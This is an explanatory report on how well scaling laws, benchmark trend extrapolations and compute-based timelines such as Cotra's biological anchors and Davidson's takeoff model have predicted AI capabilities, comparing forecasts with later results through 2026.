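Guessing also puts a floor under the score, at 25% for a test with four options. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, remove this floor by rescaling:

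adjusted score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

Correcting for guessing turns a score of 40% on a four-option test into 20%. Mislabelled or ambiguous questions can keep an excellent model below 100%. We can learn little about the trend from scores near chance or near this upper limit.

### Backtests of scores

Krajewski and colleagues relate the adjusted score, Q, directly to compute:

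−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. The equation gives the S-shaped curve that scores often follow. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side, a score that starts at 1.8% rises to 14%, then 37%, 61% and 78%.

Researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20. They fitted an equation to the benchmark scores from runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A more flexible equation had an average error of 2.5 points, although each equation was more accurate on six of the benchmarks.

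If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, a factor of 6.7 is about 14 months of growth. The researchers also fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the test doesn't show whether they could solve the hardest part of the forecasting problem, which is predicting when a model will begin to succeed at a task that all smaller models fail.

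Many earlier methods used compute to predict a smoother measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, and then used that measure to predict the score. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting the score directly from compute was more accurate on their data, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. They also cite a successful OpenAI forecast that extrapolated further, predicting GPT-4's average results on coding problems from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute. Results on individual problems were less regular and sometimes got worse as models grew.

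Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such a forecast can reach. They used Pythia, a public family of models in eight sizes, because its developers had saved versions from many stages of training and recorded the tokens used. The researchers fitted an equation to models below a compute limit and used it to predict the GSM8K result of the largest Pythia model, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. They then raised the limit and repeated the process.

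The score was the pass rate, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. For 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about one and a half orders of magnitude. If compute grew fivefold a year, an increase of two orders of magnitude would take just under three years.

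Even within that range, the error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true rate is 5%, an error of this size would give a forecast of either 3.7% or 6.7%. The study used only one target model, one family and 128 problems from GSM8K, so the limit of two orders of magnitude is a rough guide that may not apply to other models or tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried two other predictors. The first, an equation with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted the available models more closely but was not much better at predicting the largest one. The second used the probability that a model assigned to a set of correct worked solutions. Its constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as the others. A forecaster would have to predict that probability before using it for a future model.

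### How many tasks follow a predictable curve?

Researchers who publish a successful scaling law may have chosen tasks that suit it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as

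score = a × e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this criterion. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

The researchers sorted the tasks by the shape of their plots and gave no numerical threshold for a close fit, so someone else might get a somewhat different count. They also counted shapes rather than failed forecasts, and a task with a sudden jump might still follow an S-shaped curve. This partly explains why the results look so much worse than those of Krajewski and colleagues, who used an S-shaped equation, fewer benchmarks and only models that already scored above chance.

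Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared results from two research groups that had tested the same ten tasks and used some of the same training data. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a smooth curve in the other. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, and one version of the test had fewer answer options. On BoolQ, one study appeared to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho left out SIQA because a popular testing package had shipped it with a wrong answer key.

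### When the recipe changes

The constants in a scaling law depend on the training recipe, so a developer has to estimate them again after changing it. They can vary enough to reverse a prediction. Videau and colleagues' equation implied that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows when it was fitted to the Farseer grid, but rises when it was fitted to their own grid.

Changing the training data also weakens the link between loss and capability. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes or architectures differ. When the training data differ, the comparison depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. In one example from Lourie, Hu and Cho, models trained on the RedPajama data set seemed to improve faster on a question-answering test than models trained on another data set, C4, when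 loss was measured on web text. The order reversed when the researchers measured loss on program code.

Owen tried in 2024 to predict benchmark scores from compute across many developers' models, even though some developers used compute more efficiently than others. In the same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to deal with these differences. They collected the results of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, and found that three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation. Within each family, the main combined score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

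S = θ log C + ν

S is the combined score, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. A sigmoid curve, the same for all families, then converts S into a result on a harder task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted these curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and tested them on the other 30. On four tasks where others had described sudden, unpredictable gains, the combined scores predicted the larger models' results well. Training compute alone predicted them significantly less well, probably because the same amount of compute produced different capabilities in different model families.

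They also published their fitted equations in May 2024, before the next models came out. By September they had 20 new models to test, including Llama 3.1 405B, and they report that the predictions for the four tasks remained accurate. This is better evidence than a backtest, but the models released in those four months came from few separate families.

These forecasts were conditional, because the researchers needed each new model's results on the standard benchmarks to predict its results on the harder tasks. To predict from compute alone, they would have needed θ and ν for a family that did not yet exist. A laboratory can estimate these constants for its own recipe by training a few small models. An outsider forecasting the best model at a future date usually has to infer them from older families, often using compute figures whose errors distort the slope.

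## How well do trends across laboratories predict later frontier models?

To predict the best model from any laboratory, forecasters extend trends across many developers' models, because they can't hold the training recipe fixed and rarely know how much compute the leading developers used. Since 2024, these forecasts have usually been right that progress would be fast, but most have underestimated it.

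### Six ways to forecast a benchmark score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict how the best models will score on a benchmark. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly, using an S-shaped curve. The other four predict a general ability score and then convert it into a benchmark score.

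The researchers tried two ability scores. Like the main score that Ruan and colleagues used, PC-1 combines results from many benchmarks. The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

The researchers predicted the ability score by fitting a straight line to the frontier models, those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. They converted ability into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, which they fitted to all the models because they expected weaker and stronger models to follow the same curve.

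The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with the models divided into four groups by release date. Each method was fitted to the oldest group and used to predict the next one. That group was then added to the data, and the process was repeated. The table gives the typical error on frontier models, in percentage points.

| Ability score used | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
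|---|---:|---:|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

How closely the lines fit the data was a poor guide to the size of these errors. All four straight lines predicting Elo or PC-1 from compute or date had an R² of at least 0.91, yet the largest error in the table is more than twice the smallest.

Release date predicted better than compute in both methods that used an ability score, and slightly worse in the direct method. In a separate test on all the models, including those far from the frontier, compute predicted benchmark scores better than date did, with a typical error of 10.2 points against 14.6. We would expect this pattern if both compute and algorithms matter. Models released in the same month can differ enormously in size, which release date doesn't capture. At the frontier, where developers tend to use as much compute as they can, date reflects both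 growth in compute and improvements in methods, while compute leaves out the improvements in methods.

Pimpale and colleagues used date and Elo for their real forecasts, although date and PC-1 had done slightly better. Developers no longer disclose training compute for most frontier models, and PC-1 requires results on a whole set of benchmarks, but nearly every public frontier model has an Elo rating.

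The ranking of the methods is uncertain because few models were on the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. The frontier also depends on the starting variable, so the two columns may describe errors on different models. The test did not use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so it is only indirect evidence on whether date or compute would better predict that index.

### What happened by early 2026

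Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains repairs to real software, and Cybench contains tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the effort developers put into prompts, tools and the software around a model. Elicitation can matter as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple software and 62% with the best public set-up.

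To compare these forecasts with human judgement, we can use a survey in which the AI Digest asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI later reviewed their answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table shows the survey's median forecasts beside the forecasts of Pimpale and colleagues, using their high-elicitation forecasts where they gave them.

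| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 87% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The fitted method was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all three benchmarks, though that is a weak baseline. Its forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The method allowed SWE-bench Verified scores to rise to 100%, but the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had collectively solved only 87% of the problems, the same score the method predicted for the best single system.

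The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, but the comparison is unfair because the forecast assumed low elicitation and the result is the best reported score. The result also covers only five of the seven problems. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models did so about a year early, within that wide interval. According to Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), some of the team already thought the forecasts were too conservative.

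The survey respondents did about as well as the fitted method on the first two benchmarks and much better on RE-Bench, so these results provide no evidence that the method improved on informed judgement. On the survey's five benchmark questions, between 70% and 87% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result. This is good calibration, but the hundreds of intervals amount to at most five independent tests because everyone forecast the same five outcomes.

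Respondents forecast revenue less accurately than benchmarks. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

Accurate forecasts for one year also did little to settle the debate about the longer term. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected this later.

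### When the trend became steeper

A straight trend predicts later models only while its slope stays the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the slope had changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning on unusual problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. One was a straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and a second line for other models. A third allowed one bend in a line, at a date chosen by computer. The other five steepen over time, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

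Epoch AI used a similar backtest to compare the curves, adding one observation at a time. The first ECI forecasts used data up to June 2024. Before seeing the results, Epoch AI chose forecast errors over the following six months as its main measure.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting with a jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well, so the data do not show whether progress moved to a new constant rate or kept accelerating. The result was similar whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models, all the main releases from three leading developers, or daily values of the best score so far.

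On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The acceleration may therefore be limited to tasks like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

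Fitting the two lines also required hindsight. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a line to reasoning models and would probably have extended the existing trend.

To see how that forecast would have gone wrong, suppose an index had been rising by 8 points a year. A new training method then added 6 points at once and doubled the rate to 16 points a year.

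| Time since the change | Gain forecast by the old line | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 year | 8 | 22 | 14 |
| 2 years | 16 | 38 | 22 |

The jump causes most of the error at first, but after two years the steeper slope accounts for 16 of the 22 points. A forecaster who refits the trend too soon after the change can make the opposite mistake and overestimate growth. From three months before the change to three months after it, the index rises by 12 points, with 2 before the change, 6 from the jump and 4 after it. A line through those two dates has a slope of 24 points a year, which is 1.5 times the true new rate.

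Similarly, before OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model with a record score on FrontierMath, the median forecast for that benchmark in the AI Digest survey was about 30% below the eventual result. After the announcement, it was about 10% above.

A one-time jump is even harder to distinguish from a steeper slope when some models are unreleased. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's progress on a benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The old trend would have predicted only about half of the following year's gain. The blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the rate otherwise unchanged. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also had scores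 for three stronger internal models, which made the steeper line more convincing. METR cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration.

### How reasoning models weakened the link with training compute

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) described large gains in mathematics and science that year. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, had risen from about 75% to 85%. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl attributed the gains mainly to reasoning models and wrote that these had come "largely without the need for larger training runs".

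GPT-5 is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was more capable. A forecaster who knew both compute figures and relied on the old relation between compute and capability would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

This could happen because reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning, began as a small part of training. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for the main training run and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%, but may improve reasoning a lot. The new model would then appear almost directly above the old one on a chart of capability against training compute. An analyst using the common equation would have to attribute nearly all of the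 gain to algorithmic efficiency.

The next tenfold increase raises the total from 110 to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Gains from this source should therefore depend increasingly on growth in total compute. For this reason, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about METR's January 2026 measurements, predicts that horizon growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

Inference compute causes a separate problem because the same training run can now yield different levels of capability. Pimpale and colleagues left inference and all training after the main run out of their compute figures, and warned that reasoning models might therefore progress faster than they forecast. Epoch AI also notes that longer answers, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute arrived within the same few months, so one cannot tell from the trend how much each contributed.

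Better compute data would not have been enough to predict the more recent acceleration at Anthropic either. METR had access to the company's internal compute data and concluded that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence.

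Release date is still not a safe substitute for compute, since it gives no warning of a slowdown in compute growth.

### METR's doubling time as a forecast

METR's 2025 paper reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. In January 2026, METR used its revised tasks to estimate a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Other 2026 estimates are closer to four months.

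Later models allow a rough check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 eight months later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months after that. Starting from o1, the different doubling times imply these horizons:

| Doubling time | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
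|---|---:|---:|
| 7 months | 1.5 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 4 months | 2.7 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 3 months | 4.2 hours | 17 hours |
| Measured | 3 hours | 12 hours |

The seven-month trend gave forecasts that were too low by a factor of two after eight months and by more than four after fourteen. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and even the lower bound is nearly double the forecast. The faster rates gave closer forecasts, but METR had raised them only as a possibility in 2025, and analysts later estimated them partly from the models in the table.

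Some of the apparent acceleration comes from revising the tasks, which steepened the trend. METR noted that the new doubling time was still within the confidence interval of the old estimate. However, that interval covers how the estimate might vary with an entirely different set of tasks, and the old and new sets overlap substantially.

Increasing task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain part of the rapid growth in time horizons up to the end of 2024, when the best models passed through that range, but it can't explain the growth since o1, whose horizon was already 40 minutes. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the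 horizon doubled about every 3.4 months.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that METR had timed poorly. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, an untested source of error that could change the doubling time.

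Forecasters who noticed the faster growth could still underestimate it. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of the year. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month, and in the same post she calls her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

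METR's tasks then became too easy to test such a forecast. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the limit of what METR could reliably measure. It would have been hard to distinguish a 20-hour horizon, which would have matched the old trend, from a 60-hour horizon far above it. The critic Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI, so the two measures gave different impressions of the model.

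In METR's November revision, Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

### Do the horizons apply to real research?

Naam thinks benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do in real research, and he argues that the gap is growing. He points out that the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

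Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support part of this argument. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. If we place each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and draw a curve like METR's through these figures, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16.

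Both 80% figures are extrapolations to much shorter tasks and could be badly wrong, but they show how growth can look rapid at one success rate and slow at another, because the agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. The horizon of about two hours in October is also far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured on its own tasks in the spring, so an accurate forecast of benchmark results can still mispredict performance on the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

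### A plateau fitted to the same data

Not everyone who extended the horizon data expected rapid growth to continue. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a curve that eventually levels off to METR's 15 record-setting models up to November 2025:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The curve steepens until the inflection point, at half its ceiling, and then flattens. METR had placed that point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

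Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts 64 times as much as a 50% error on a 4-minute one, so the last few models largely determine the fit. They also scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

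We can test the predicted ceiling against later models. Ge and colleagues do not give the ceiling in hours, but it should be twice the horizon at the inflection point, in June 2025. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of about 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of about 137 minutes in August. The June horizon should lie between these values, so the ceiling would be between about 3 and 4.6 hours.

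Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released days after the last model in their data, passed that ceiling with a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the original tasks. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview reached about 12 hours and at least 16 on the revised tasks. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about 7 hours. This curve has therefore failed, although the uncertainty around any one model is large.

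Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to test. It multiplies one S-shaped curve for an AI model's basic ability by another for its reasoning. They show mathematically that a product of several such curves, with inflection points spread out in time, grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point and then levels off. On this view, the long exponential trend comes from separate inventions, each of which eventually stops improving, and will continue only if developers keep finding new ones.

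They estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined curve follows METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from the models of early 2026 cannot show which is right. Both forecasts were probably too low for that period. METR's finding in November that some capabilities were still growing exponentially is only weak evidence against a plateau, because the tasks had changed again and a curve with an inflection point in June would have barely begun to flatten. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves cannot show whether an S-shaped curve fits better, because none of the eight was S-shaped.

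Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they did not claim to have proved that progress will stop. Their simpler curve failed, but the idea of successive inventions remains plausible.

### How many independent tests are there?

These studies contain far fewer independent tests than reported results. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 cover three benchmarks, but a few leading models determined the results on all three. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the three errors provide only as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

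Epoch AI's ECI forecasts start from June 2024 and its study appeared in April 2026, so the forecasts can cover at most three complete, non-overlapping six-month periods. The study's four measures also share many models. Ten of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used came out in 2024 or 2025, and only three companies developed those ten.

There is even less evidence about breaks in trends. The arrival of reasoning models is one clear case, and the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 may be another. One or two cases are too few to estimate how often such breaks occur or whether the next one will speed up or slow progress.

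## How have compute-based forecasts of advanced AI turned out?

Some forecasts use growth in effective compute to predict when AI could do most human work. Nobody has confirmed that such a system exists, so we cannot yet score the predicted dates. We can compare the forecasts' assumptions with later data and see how much correcting those assumptions changes the dates.

### Cotra's biological anchors

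Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer would be able and willing to pay for training transformative AI (TAI). She first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. No such system existed to measure, so she used the human brain as a guide. Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed that an artificial network would need ten times that.

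Her main calculation was

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K and α are constants taken from scaling laws, and K × P^α gives the number of training examples. H, the effective horizon, is how many seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback. H describes the training problem, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes what a finished system can do.

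With F at 10¹⁶, about 10¹³ examples and an effective horizon H of one hour (3,600 seconds), training takes about 3.6 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra used wide distributions instead of single values. She considered values of H from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore divided the calculation into three hypotheses with different horizons and added three others. She gave each of the six a probability of describing the smallest amount of compute that would be enough.

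| Hypothesis | Basis for the compute needed | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, H up to about 17 minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, H up to about 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, H up to about 32 years | 15% |
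| Evolution | What all animal brains computed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

The median estimates for the brain-like networks alone ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what the game-playing system AlphaStar had used, because a company would probably have trained transformative AI already if so little compute were enough.

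The rest of the model compares this requirement with what a developer could afford. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles about every 2.5 years, slowing as it approaches 1% of the largest economy's output.

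Suppose TAI would take 10³⁴ FLOP with the methods of 2025. At 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, Cotra's revised figure from 2022, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 2.6 million times too little. Affordable compute then grows 1.74-fold a year. If the requirement halves every three years, the gap shrinks 2.2-fold a year and closes in about 19 years, in 2044. A requirement ten times higher would add three years. Cotra in effect repeated this comparison across her distribution of compute requirements. Her probability of TAI by a given year was the share of the distribution that was affordable by then.

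Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's early review, *Biological Anchors*. She rounded the median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Some supporters never read the forecast as a precise date. Karnofsky defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to limit the range of plausible dates.

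### What Davidson's model added

Tom Davidson extended this approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had also published Cotra's work. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes the core of Cotra's report as a three-factor model. Two of the factors are the compute needed with 2020 algorithms and the rate at which new ideas reduce that requirement. Cotra had assumed the requirement would decline exponentially at a steady rate.

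Davidson made that rate depend on research. In his simulation, people, money and AI systems help improve software and chips. Each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so inputs that grow by 18% a year raise efficiency by about 23% a year. Once AI systems can do some of the research, progress speeds up, and investment grows as people see how useful the systems are.

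He also replaced the single threshold with a gradual increase in the share of tasks AI could do. In his model, full automation required 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods, in line with Cotra's range. AI that could do 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, required about four orders of magnitude less, and AI that could do 1% required about two orders of magnitude less than that.

According to Alexander, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The feedback from AI to research matters most near the end of the simulation, so data from earlier years are a poor test of it.

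### The 2025 report card

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's later estimates. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used the comparison to judge Cotra's forecast too. The first and last rows below give his figures for annual growth. The middle row gives his later estimate for physical compute beside the value that his other two figures imply.

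| | Cotra and Davidson | Later estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold each year, about three times the 3.6-fold growth the two forecasters expected. Over five years, that difference compounds to a gap of about 230-fold, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for 77% of the gap. The rest comes from physical compute, partly because neither model included the growing length of training runs.

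The forecasts were too low in every version, and the gap may be larger. Crox's text gives growth of about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and a later rate of about 12-fold, which implies a gap of about 2,500-fold after five years. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also imply growth of only about 2.2-fold a year, as in the worked example.

Alexander considers the forecasts of spending and price pretty close, and credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. This assessment applies to growth rates, and the forecast levels looked less accurate when Hadshar checked them in 2023. Cotra's forecast of FLOP per dollar was already wrong, and she had forecast a $1 billion training run for 2025, more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive run by 2023.

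Cotra started from the AlexNet estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered that rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like image recognition but not for transformative AI. Without that adjustment, her error would have been about 30% smaller on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error came from relying on a study of an old and fairly easy task.

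Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist identified the same weakness soon afterwards. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later predicted faster algorithmic progress and criticised the model for treating the rates of progress in algorithms and prices as fixed rather than uncertain. The model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now favour, and wider uncertainty about these rates would have raised that probability.

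### Would other forecasters have done better?

Hadshar's post compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from people who had no stake in the model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Of these, 31 or 32 answered each question that corresponded to Cotra's inputs.

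| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training budget doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute required halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 when the superforecasters' answers replace hers. Their forecast of slow growth in spending makes the most difference. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that training costs had already passed that figure by 2023.

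Their rate of algorithmic progress was closer to later estimates than Cotra's was, although their question concerned image recognition and ran only to 2030. So the group with the better estimate of the input Alexander blames got a date 40 years later than Cotra's. Both dates come from the same model structure and compute requirement, so the gap shows how much the other inputs matter.

### Was only one parameter wrong?

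Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's model was sound but that one badly estimated parameter made the result wrong. We can check this by assuming constant growth rates. He puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it closes that gap in 21.6 years, in 2042. Correcting only algorithmic progress raises growth to 8.3-fold a year and moves the date to 2033. Correcting physical compute as well moves it to 2032.

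So if the distance was right, one wrong rate explains most of the error. Alexander adds that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, which he says matches current opinion. But Crox changed the compute requirement too. His separate runs of the model gave these dates for full automation:

| Growth rates | FLOP needed, with 2022 methods | Date |
|---|---:|---:|
| Davidson's | 10³⁶ | 2040 |
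| Epoch AI's | 10³⁶ | late 2034 |
| Davidson's | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's | 2 × 10³² | late 2028 |

The new growth rates alone bring the date forward by about five years, and the new requirement alone by eight. Crox's summary date of 2030 is an average over several scenarios that make both changes, and it also allows for slower growth in compute and algorithms as costs rise.

Crox got the lower requirement by judging how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already do. He put those systems at about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, from a plausible range of 1% to 10%. He then used Davidson's curve to estimate how much more effective compute it would take to automate 100%. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence. In his pessimistic scenario, he assumed 1%, a larger increase in effective compute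 to reach 100%, and much slower growth, which moved the date to the mid-2030s.

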